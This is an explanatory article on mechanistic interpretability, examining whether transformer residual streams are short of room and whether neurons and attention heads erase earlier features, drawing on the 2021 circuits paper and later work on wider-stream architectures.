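# The residual stream as shared bandwidth, and the evidence that neurons and attention heads erase earlier features

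## What is the residual stream, and what is claimed about it?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. For each input token, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, to which every part of the network adds its output. Information that one layer computes about a token can reach later layers only through this vector. The vector has a fixed length (768 numbers in the language model GPT-2 Small), so thousands of components share its limited capacity.

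Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in December 2021. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithms it runs. In a few sentences, this long paper suggests that room in the residual stream is scarce and that some components manage it much as a program manages memory, by clearing out what earlier components left there.

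### One token's vector on its way through the network

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the next token should be "Paris", to illustrate how a transformer might recall a fact. We will follow the vector at the last position, where the token is "in".

It begins as an embedding. The network has a table with one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vector for "in". GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. Every other token in the input gets its own vector in the same way, and the network applies the same weights to all of them.

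The vector then passes through a stack of blocks (12 in GPT-2 Small). Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small, which work independently of each other. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. For each position $i$, a head computes a set of attention weights $A_{ij}$, positive numbers that sum to 1, over that position and the earlier ones. It then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

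$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ compresses it to a short vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 Small), and $W_O$ expands the result to the stream's full length. Their product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the head's output-value matrix. The attention weights determine where the head takes information from, and $W_{OV}$ determines which information it takes and in what form it adds it. In the Eiffel Tower example, a head at "in" puts most of its attention weight on the position of "Tower", where earlier layers have already written something like "located in Paris", and copies that information to "in". A head can also put its weight on the position it is writing to, and its output is then roughly $W_{OV}x_i$, a transformed copy of the stream it adds to.

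An MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small, and each neuron contributes one term:

$$n(x) = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}} .$$

The input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ are both vectors as long as the stream. The dot product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ measures how much of the direction $w_{\text{in}}$ the stream contains. The activation function $f$, in GPT-2 a curve named GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. What comes out is a single number, the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds that many copies of $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. So the input weights are the direction a neuron responds to and the output weights are the direction it adds. Both live in the same space, which makes it meaningful to compare them. (The formula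 leaves out bias terms, and many newer models use a gated neuron with a second reading direction, which needs a formula of its own.)

A component "reads" from the stream by taking dot products with it and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Before each read, layer normalisation takes a copy of the stream, leaving the stream itself unchanged. It subtracts the mean of the copy's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction and the shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed operation, so it can be folded into the weights of the component that does the reading. After this folding, the division rescales the component's input by an amount that varies from token to token, but doesn't change its direction.

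After the last block, the network normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Paris" gets a high probability.

Since every component only ever adds, the final vector at a given position is a plain sum:

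$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{layers}} \Big( \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x) + \sum_{\text{neurons}} n(x) \Big),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and each $h$ and $n$ depends on the stream as it stood when that component read it. If one stops the sum after any layer, the result is the input to the next layer. This is less ordinary than it looks. Residual networks for images, the closest relatives of this design, also carry a running sum, but as Elhage and colleagues note, they put it through a nonlinear function along the way or whenever a layer accesses it.

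No single entry of the vector, say number 17 out of 768, has a meaning of its own. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The residual stream is therefore only loosely comparable to computer memory, because it has directions instead of numbered cells, and a component cannot overwrite its contents the way a program overwrites a cell.

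### Features, directions and overlap

Components are usually described as writing features to the stream. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as that this token is the last one in "Eiffel Tower" or that this text is Python code. Nanda admits that this definition is fuzzy. The working hypothesis in most of this research is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, and that the feature's strength is the vector's component along that direction. This suits the architecture, because a component can read such a feature with just a dot product.

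To say how far two directions agree, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. A cosine of −1 between a neuron's input and output weights therefore determines the direction in which the neuron writes, but not how much it writes.

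Features whose directions are all at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 such directions. In superposition, the model stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, so the features interfere. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1 and the second feature is active with strength 5. Reading the first feature with a dot product then gives a value that is 0.5 too high, even if that feature is absent. Such errors stay small when few features are active at once, but they can add up when many are. A feature that is no longer needed keeps adding error for as long as it stays in the stream. If models do clear away old features, reducing this interference is the most natural reason.

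### What the 2021 paper claimed

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing itself. Because layers read from and write to the stream linearly, multiplying an early component's output weights by a later one's input weights shows how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. They call these products virtual weights. Attention heads, which work in small subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions, can write to entirely separate parts of the stream and never affect each other.

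*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also claims that information, once added, stays in its subspace "unless another layer actively deletes it", and so describes the stream's dimensions as something like "memory" or "bandwidth". This persistence follows from the stream being a sum, in which a term remains unless another term pointing the other way cancels it. A feature can still fade in a weaker sense, because layer normalisation divides by the size of the whole stream. If later components add a great deal to the stream, an old feature keeps its full size there but makes up a smaller share of what the next component reads.

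They then argue that bandwidth should be in very high demand, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This is an expectation, and they don't measure a shortage. Perhaps because of this demand, they write, they have seen "hints" that some neurons and heads play a "memory management" role, reading in what other layers have written and writing out its negative. This idea led to the later research.

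The word "hints" rests on two observations, both given in a note to that sentence. First, some MLP neurons have a very negative cosine similarity between their input and output weights. When such a neuron fires, it subtracts from the stream along roughly the direction that made it fire. Second, some attention heads have large negative eigenvalues in their output-value matrix and attend mostly to the present token. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so: $W_{OV}v = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is −0.8 and the head attends wholly to its own position, the head writes back −0.8 times whatever it reads along $v$. Attention to the present token matters because a head that attends elsewhere writes the negative of another token's information, and the stream at the present token may not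 contain that information to cancel.

Both signs are suggestive, but the one about heads needs more care. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so negative eigenvalues stand out only if they are large or if a head has far more of them than chance would give. Elsewhere, the paper uses positive eigenvalues as evidence of copying. It multiplies each head's output-value matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model are significantly copying. The paper also notes that eigenvalues are an imperfect summary. When the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it supposedly copies. The same caveat must apply to negative eigenvalues as evidence of deletion.

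"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" adds a caveat to the two hints. The mechanisms may be generic ones for clearing memory, but they may also delete information conditionally, "operating only in some cases". Suppose an early layer reads the token "Apple" and writes the feature "fruit", and a later neuron subtracts "fruit" whenever the surrounding text is about computers. That neuron reads a feature and writes its negative, as the hypothesis describes, but it is correcting a wrong guess, which would be useful even in a model with spare capacity in its residual stream.

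This evidence is thin. The paper gives no count of such neurons or heads, no cosine or eigenvalue for any of them, no plot, and no name of a model in which they occur. The observation about neurons cannot come from the models the paper analyses in detail, because those have at most two layers and no MLP neurons. The paper does say that experiments on large models informed its framework. It also credits Nelson Elhage with discovering the evidence of memory management, and says this discovery helped shape the picture of the stream as a communication channel. Because the hints helped shape that picture, they cannot also be counted as a successful prediction of it.

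The paper reported only "hints" of memory management, and later work was slow to test them. In February 2023 Chris Olah, who led the original project, added a summary of follow-up research to the paper. The summary covers superposition, the difficulty of interpreting MLP neurons, and the composition of attention heads, but it lists no study of memory management. At that time, interpretability researchers still considered it an open problem whether memory-management neurons exist in public models and, if so, whether they clean up specific features.

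### Three claims in one

The phrase "memory management" runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

(a) Room in the residual stream is scarce.

(b) Some components remove what earlier components wrote.

(c) They do so in order to free room.

From here on, "erasure" means removal in the sense of (b), where a later component reads an earlier component's output and writes its negative. "Memory management" means erasure for the reason given in (c).

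Claims (a) and (b) could each hold without the other. A model short of room might work despite the interference, or never write its less useful features, and the imaginary "Apple" neuron is an example of erasure without a shortage of room. Claim (c) requires both claims and a particular reason for the erasure. A network has no intentions, so "in order to" has to mean that training favoured the erasing weights because clearing a direction made other features easier to read, and not because the erased feature was wrong or would have pushed the prediction too far.

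The claims also need different evidence. Counting components and dimensions bears on (a), though the number of neurons is not the number of features in use. A neuron's weights can show that it is built in a way that would erase earlier output, but establishing (b) requires running the model and showing that a particular later component shrinks a particular earlier component's output. Establishing (c) requires still more, because correcting a mistake and clearing memory can look identical in the stream.

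## Do many components share the stream, and is room in it scarce?

Claim (a) says that room in the residual stream is scarce. For that to be true, many components must send information through the stream at once, and the crowding must make the model's predictions worse. The weights of trained models provide good evidence that many components share the stream. The usual argument for crowding is based on counting neurons and is weaker than it seems. Experiments on models with extra room are a better test.

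### Virtual weights and separate subspaces

The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product $w_{\text{in}}^{(2)} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{(1)}$ of the later neuron's input weights and the earlier neuron's output weights. For two layers, the virtual weights form the matrix $W_I^{(2)} W_O^{(1)}$, where $W_O^{(1)}$ holds the earlier layer's output weights and $W_I^{(2)}$ holds the later layer's input weights. For two MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, this matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, but its rank is at most 768 because the residual stream has 768 dimensions. At most 768 independent combinations of the earlier layer's 3,072 activations can therefore reach the later layer, even if no other component uses the stream.

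Virtual weights cover only the direct path. If a component between two neurons cancels the earlier neuron's output, the virtual weight between them stays the same, but the later neuron receives none of that output.

Attention heads have three sets of input weights. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query, a short vector that it reads from the stream at its own position, with keys, which it reads at the positions it might attend to. The information it then moves is a third vector, the value. An earlier head can influence a later one through any of the three. To measure how strongly it does so, Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score,

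$$\frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F},$$

where $W_1$ is the output-value matrix of the earlier head, $W_2$ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads only directions at right angles to everything the earlier head writes. For two unrelated matrices it comes out near $1/\sqrt{d}$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions, which is about 0.036 in GPT-2 Small.

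GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, enough for twelve heads to have entirely separate 64-dimensional subspaces. But the model has 144 heads, which would need 9,216 dimensions. So either heads overlap or they use far fewer than 64 dimensions each.

### Channels one or two dimensions wide

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels in trained models, mainly in GPT-2 Small. They started from a group of heads whose cooperation earlier research had already explained. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A head in layer 3 registers that "John" occurs twice, four "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name to avoid, and a "mover head" in layer 9 copies the other name. (Inhibition here means lowering the mover head's attention to a name. The name stays in the stream,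 so this is not erasure.)

The composition score for whole heads turned out to be mostly noise. Pairs of heads that were known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of 64 pieces,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} .$$

Each piece reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. In one inhibition head, a single piece's composition score with the mover head was about five standard deviations above the average piece's score. The head in layer 3 reached the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. So these channels take up one or two of the stream's 768 dimensions.

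Interventions confirmed that the channels affect the model's behavior. When Merullo and colleagues deleted the best-scoring piece of a single inhibition head, the mover head's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" usually fell by 7 to 14%, though one of the four heads showed little effect. They also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of that piece's direction, and could control which name the mover head avoided by changing the multiple. The channel carries the position of the name to avoid (first or second), not the name itself. Swapping its contents between two nearly identical sentences reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5% and reversed its answer in 35% of cases.

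This is strong evidence that a few channels exist, but it doesn't show how many there are. The researchers knew in advance which heads to examine, and they found no comparable channel through keys. The channels are also narrow, which is some evidence against scarcity. If heads typically need one or two dimensions for a message, messages from 144 heads fit into 768 dimensions much more easily than the figure of 9,216 suggests.

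However, one of these channels does become crowded. Merullo and colleagues built a task in which the prompt lists some objects, then lists all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 Small did worse on longer lists. The researchers took three directions that the inhibition heads write to, set the heads' outputs to many points in this three-dimensional space, and recorded which object the mover head attended to. The space was divided into wedges, roughly one for each object in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and began to break up.

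At least for short lists, the model made errors partly because it failed to put the right vector into a channel that had space for it. When the researchers set the activations to a region that matched the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. Accuracy with eight objects reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The channel also occupies only three of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the model could in principle have learned to use a fourth, so these errors don't establish that the stream is short of room.

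### A format that many components share

A format that components all over the network can read is the opposite extreme from a private channel between a few heads. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe such a format in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction in the stream that represents the model's readiness to produce that token, now or later in the text. They did this by measuring how a small change in the stream affects the model's later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. They report that these directions connect through the weights to more components, both earlier and later ones, than other directions do.

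This shared format has a limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues approximated stream vectors with as few token directions as possible, stopping when another one helped no more than a random direction. The median number of token directions active at once was about 25 in a band of layers that begins about a third of the way through the network, and close to zero before that. The active directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions would explain. A separate analysis split the activations into candidate features. Most of these did not line up with the token directions, and many of those that didn't carried low-level information about grammar and bookkeeping.

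So this limit applies to only one kind of content, which makes up a minority of what the stream contains. In the same band of layers, the full set of token directions spreads over most of the stream's dimensions, even though only a few dozen of these directions are active at any one time. Superposition works best when many features are possible but few are active at once, so a simple count of components is a poor measure of crowding.

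### Counting neurons

Elhage and colleagues point out that in a 50-layer transformer with four MLP neurons per residual stream dimension in each layer, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream by layer 25, and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it. Even the shallower GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers for 768 dimensions, or 48 per dimension, with half in the first six layers and half in the last six.

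The neurons' output directions must therefore overlap, but the stream isn't necessarily full at any given token, because only some neurons are strongly active at that token. Several neurons may also write the same feature, and a feature that one neuron writes may be useful to many others.

Another finding in the 2021 paper suggests that room in the stream is less scarce. Elhage and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the embeddings and unembeddings of their models. In models with a wide stream, both were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Analysing the two sets together, the researchers found some dimensions that both used and some that only one used. They concluded that representing the current token and the prediction of the next one, which every model has to do, leaves most dimensions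 free for other layers to store information in.

It is unclear how far this finding generalises, because the paper gives no figure for the fraction and doesn't name the models. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit it poorly. In that model's last layers, the token directions come close to the unembedding and spread over even more of the stream than in the middle layers. The two analyses need not contradict each other, because they cover different models and the fraction also depends on how much of the variance is to be captured.

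### What overlap costs

A better measure of crowding is the error that overlap causes when a component reads a feature. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. If we rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis, the cosine of the two vectors is the first entry of $v$. The squares of the $d$ entries of $v$ sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine is therefore zero on average and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.036 for GPT-2 Small.

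Now suppose a component reads one feature while $k$ others are active at strength 1. Each of them adds its own cosine to the reading. If the directions are independent, the variances of these errors add up to $k/d$, which gives a noise level of

$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{k/d} .$$

With $d = 768$ and $k = 100$, the noise level is 0.36. If other components erase half of the active features, so that $k = 50$, it falls to 0.26. This drop can matter a good deal for what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron should fire when the feature is present at strength 1 and stay off when it is absent, with its threshold at 0.5. If the noise is roughly normally distributed, the neuron fires by mistake about once in 12 times at a noise level of 0.36, and about once in 40 times at 0.26.

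Because only the ratio $k/d$ matters, erasing half of the active features reduces the noise exactly as much as doubling the width of the stream. If the features have different strengths $a_i$, the noise is $\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 / d}$, so a single leftover feature of strength 5 adds as much noise as 25 features of strength 1. If erasure serves to free room, we would expect it to target strong features.

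Trained models don't necessarily behave like this. Training can place features that often occur together at nearly right angles, and it can set a neuron's threshold so that small errors have no effect. It can also give related features similar directions, in which case the errors no longer average out. $k$ is also hard to measure. The 25 active token directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are only part of the total. In a stream as narrow as GPT-2 Small's, those 25 directions alone would produce a noise level of 0.18.

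Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect this kind of overlap with the performance of real models. They distinguish two regimes in a toy model. In weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, without interference. In strong superposition, it represents all features, and they overlap. The squared overlap then falls in proportion to $1/d$, as it does for random directions, and so does the loss. (Loss is the average negative log probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better.) Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models are in the strong regime and quantitatively match the toy model's predictions.

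If they are right, narrow streams do reduce accuracy. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the stream's width, because a wider transformer is also larger in every other way. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculated that doubling the stream of a model with the shape of GPT-2 Medium, while keeping its other dimensions fixed, doubles the number of parameters and raises the computation per example by about 94%. Any of these changes could explain the lower loss.

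### Models with a larger stream

Several groups have therefore designed transformers in which the stream can grow while the layers stay about the same size. Mak and Flanigan replaced each token's vector with a matrix $M$. A component stores a short vector $x$ (64 numbers, as in GPT-2's heads) under a learned key $w$ by adding $w x^{\top}$ to the matrix. Another component reads with its own key $r$ by computing $r^{\top} M$, which returns $x$ multiplied by $r \cdot w$, so it gets the stored vector back if the keys match and nothing if they are at right angles. Random keys overlap less when they are longer, with a typical cosine of 0.29 for 12 entries (a stream of 768 numbers) and 0.125 for 64 entries (4,096 numbers). Doubling the stream in this design adds less than 1% to the model's parameters and computation.

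Hyper-Connections, a design that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, takes a different route and gives each token several parallel streams, typically four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}} X_l + (H^{\text{post}})^{\top} F\big(H^{\text{pre}} X_l\big),$$

where the rows of $X_l$ are the streams and $F$ is an attention or MLP layer. The weights $H^{\text{pre}}$ combine the four streams into one vector of ordinary width for the layer to read, $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and the matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with each other. Training sets all three, and they depend partly on the input.

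This mixing caused problems in large models. Xie and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the mixing matrices of successive layers could together amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) require $H^{\text{res}}$ to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to 1. This reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6 times. DeepSeek later used mHC in the models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. Researchers have only begun to study how trained models use the extra streams, according to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026).

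Xie and colleagues also mention MUDDFormer, a 2025 design that densely connects layers, with connection strengths that vary with the input. A layer that can read an earlier layer's output through these connections depends less on the shared sum, which could be another way to relieve crowding.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, changed the update itself and built in an erase step. In this design, a layer's output only sets a direction $k$, a vector of length 1, and two small added networks compute a target value $v$ and a step size $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The new stream is

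$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \beta\,(v - k \cdot x_l)\,k .$$

The term $-\beta\,(k \cdot x_l)\,k$ removes what the stream already holds along $k$, and $\beta v k$ writes the new content. At $\beta = 1$, $v$ fully replaces the old value, and at $\beta = 0$ nothing changes. The update leaves directions at right angles to $k$ unchanged. The researchers trained one version with an ordinary stream and others with a stream four times as large.

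Each result below compares a modified model with an ordinary transformer from the same study. Losses from different studies are not comparable because the training texts differ. Zhang and colleagues trained the three smallest models, which have about 124 million parameters and the same shape as GPT-2 Small, on 49 billion tokens each.

| Design | Size of the stream | Loss (ordinary transformer) | Cost |
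|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Matrix Transformer, 305 million parameters | 4 times | 2.91 (3.02) | 25% fewer parameters and 28% less computation, but 7.2 seconds per training step instead of 4.1 |
| mHC, 27 billion parameters | 4 times | lower by 0.021 | 6.7% more training time |
| Hyper-Connections | 4 times | 2.836 (2.854) | about 20 hours of training, against about 9 at the ordinary model's measured speed |
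| Deep Delta Learning, ordinary stream | same | 2.848 (2.854) | 12% slower training |
| Deep Delta Learning, larger stream | 4 times | 2.833 (2.854) | 23% slower training |

### Do the gains come from room or from easier training?

All the models with a larger stream have a lower loss than their baselines. But the new designs also change how signals and gradients travel through the network. This could make the models easier to train, which would lower the loss even if room in the stream was never scarce.

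In the cleanest test, Mak and Flanigan trained six models of a new design with the shape of GPT-2 Small. They changed only the length of the keys, which varied the stream from 384 to 4,096 numbers while parameters and computation differed by less than 1%. The loss on held-out text fell with every increase in stream size, and the 4,096-number model needed 25% fewer training tokens to reach the final loss of the 768-number model. With a stream of 768 numbers, the new design ended at a training loss of 3.42, compared with 3.43 for an ordinary transformer, so it gave almost no benefit until the stream was enlarged.

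This is good evidence that GPT-2-sized models could use more room than they have. However, key length also appears in Mak and Flanigan's formulas for how the size of signals and gradients changes at the start of training, so longer keys might help a little for that reason too. The result alone is also weak evidence about models of current size, because the largest models in these experiments had about 400 million parameters.

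It is harder to tell what the extra streams do in Hyper-Connections. Xie and colleagues switched on the three sets of learned weights one after another. Learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, adding learned reading brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned writing brought it to 0.027. They conclude that exchanging information between streams matters most. But when only mixing is learned, every layer still reads the plain average of the four streams and adds the same output to all of them. Mixing can then help only by changing how much each earlier output counts in that average. This includes letting old content fade, which is close to erasure.

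mHC rules out that option. Because the columns of its mixing matrix sum to 1, mixing can move content from one stream to another but leaves the sum of the streams unchanged. If every layer read the plain average and wrote equally to all streams, mHC would compute exactly what an ordinary transformer computes. Its gain of 0.021 must therefore come from layers that treat the streams differently, which is possible only if the streams hold different things. mHC also beat unconstrained Hyper-Connections on seven of eight benchmarks, so the ability to fade old content through mixing can't be essential. (The comparison flatters mHC somewhat, given how unstable its rival was.) Nor does smoother training seem to explain the gain over the ordinary transformer, since the gradients of the two models behaved about equally well.

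Even so, the gain is small for a stream four times as large. Suppose, in line with the results of Liu and colleagues, that the part of the loss due to interference is proportional to $1/d$, and that four streams work like one stream of four times the width. The change would then remove three quarters of that part, which would total only about 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter model with a single stream. The true figure could well be higher, because the extra streams add storage but each layer still reads a vector of the ordinary width, where features can still interfere.

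In Deep Delta Learning, Zhang and colleagues compared storage with erasure by training control models that lacked only the erase term. The ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.8543. With the larger stream, the loss was 2.8406 without erasing and 2.8329 with it, so about two thirds of the total gain remained without the erase term. With the ordinary stream, the control model had a loss of 2.8608, worse than the ordinary transformer, and the erase term lowered it to 2.8482. Erasing therefore reduced the loss by 0.0126 in the ordinary stream and 0.0077 in the larger one, as one would expect if erasing and widening relieve the same shortage. But the researchers trained each configuration only once, and the difference of 0.005 between these reductions could be chance. The control models may also be unfairly weak, since even the one with the larger stream, which had a lower loss than the ordinary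 transformer, scored below it on the average of eight language tasks.

In the next larger model, with 354 million parameters, Deep Delta Learning lowered the loss by only 0.0014 with an ordinary stream, while the best version with the larger stream lowered it by 0.0295. So an explicit erase step alone helped very little at this size. Perhaps ordinary transformers have little need to overwrite old content, or perhaps they already do it well enough, since a layer can add a negative vector if it can compute how much to remove.

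## How could a neuron or an attention head erase what was written earlier?

A component can only add to the residual stream, so it can erase earlier content only by adding the negative of what was written. How much it removes depends on its weights, the size of the stream and, for a head, where the head attends. The gain measures the combined effect of these factors. It is the change a component makes along a direction, divided by the amount already there. A gain of −1 erases the old content completely, and a gain of −0.2 removes a fifth of it.

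### The gain of a single neuron

Take an ungated neuron (the kind in GPT-2) with the simplest common activation function, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Let $\sigma$ be the number by which layer normalisation divides the stream at this token, and ignore the neuron's bias. When the neuron is active, its activation is $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x / \sigma$.

Let $a$ be the amount the stream holds along the neuron's input direction, so that $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = \lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\, a$. The neuron adds $\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\, a / \sigma$ copies of $w_{\text{out}}$, and each copy changes the amount along the input direction by $\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$. The total change is therefore

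$$\Delta a = g\,a, \qquad g = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})}{\sigma} .$$

Afterwards the stream holds $(1 + g)\,a$ along that direction. A gain $g$ below −1 reverses the feature's sign, and a gain of −2 does so without changing the feature's strength.

The strength of the erasure depends on both the cosine and the factor $\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert / \sigma$. A neuron with a cosine of −0.95 removes less than a tenth of what it reads if this factor is 0.1, while a neuron with a cosine of −0.5 removes everything along its input direction if the factor is 2.

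A neuron can erase one component of the stream while writing to another, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{out}} = (-0.8, 0.6)$ and $\sigma = 1$. Both weight vectors have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, so the gain is also −0.8. If the stream is (2, 1), the activation is 2, the neuron adds (−1.6, 1.2), and the stream becomes (0.4, 2.2). The neuron has removed 80% of the first component and added 0.75 units to the second for each unit removed. The stream's length is still √5, so in this case the neuron has replaced content without shortening the stream.

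In general, a neuron with a negative cosine $c$ writes $\sqrt{1 - c^2}/|c|$ units sideways for each unit it removes. This limits how much room it can free. The noise from leftover features depends on the sum of their squared strengths. If the sideways part goes into directions that were empty, that sum changes from $a^2$ to

$$a^2 \left[ (1+g)^2 + g^2\, \frac{1-c^2}{c^2} \right] ,$$

which is smallest at $g = -c^2$, where it equals $(1-c^2)\,a^2$. So a neuron with a cosine of −0.8 can remove at most 64% of the squared strength, and one with a cosine of −0.5 at most 25%. If the cosine is weaker than about −0.71, full erasure puts more into the stream than it takes out. A neuron that did nothing except free room should therefore have a cosine close to −1.

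*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which GPT-2's neurons have cosines within about ±0.8. By the formula above, even the neurons with the most negative cosines write about three quarters of a unit of new content for each unit they remove. This new content can be useful. When a neuron replaces one guess about the next word with another, the new content is the new guess.

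Neurons in the same layer can also cancel the parts of each other's outputs that are perpendicular to the direction being erased. Suppose one neuron has input weights (1, 1) and output weights (−0.5, 0.5), and another has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (−0.5, −0.5). Both have an input-output cosine of 0. If the stream is (2, 0), each has an activation of 2, and they add (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which together reduce the stream to zero. A search for single neurons with negative cosines would miss this pair, so a layer may erase more than we would infer from its individual neurons' cosines.

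### Signs, thresholds and GELU

If the stream in the first example is (−2, 1), the neuron's activation is zero and the stream doesn't change. This doesn't matter for a feature that is either absent or positive, such as "this text is Python code". But some features use both signs of one direction, for instance one sign for singular and the other for plural. Erasing these takes a second ReLU neuron that reads and writes along the first axis with the signs reversed.

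*Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) uses such pairs in a mathematical construction that replaces a stored number $v$ with a new number $r$. Any number equals its ReLU minus the ReLU of its negative, so two neurons can subtract $v$ whatever its sign, and two more can add $r$. GPT-2 Small has exactly four neurons per stream dimension in each MLP layer, so overwriting every dimension once in this way would take an entire layer. Because erasing uses so many neurons, training should favour it only where the leftover content does real harm.

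A negative bias also acts as a threshold. With a bias of −1, the neuron in the first example has an activation of 1 instead of 2 and removes 40% of the first component instead of 80%. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$. This multiplies the gain by the same probability, which is about 98% at $z = 2$, 84% at $z = 1$ and 50% near zero. The negative bias and GELU both make a neuron remove a larger share of strong features than of weak ones. That would suit memory management, because strong leftovers add the most noise, but it would equally suit a neuron that corrects overconfident guesses.

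### Why exact cancellation is hard

A neuron's weights are fixed after training, but $\sigma$ varies from token to token. Suppose a neuron has a gain of −1 when $\sigma$ is 10, so it erases a feature completely. When $\sigma$ is 12.5, its gain is −0.8 and a fifth of the feature remains. When $\sigma$ is 8, its gain is −1.25, which leaves a quarter of the feature with its sign flipped.

In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) argue that this makes it hard for a model to delete a vector by writing its negative. They suggest that later layers can more easily overshadow old content by writing larger vectors. In GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, they found that the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. It grows almost fivefold over those layers, so a feature that stays unchanged in the stream shrinks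 to about a fifth of its original size in the normalised copy.

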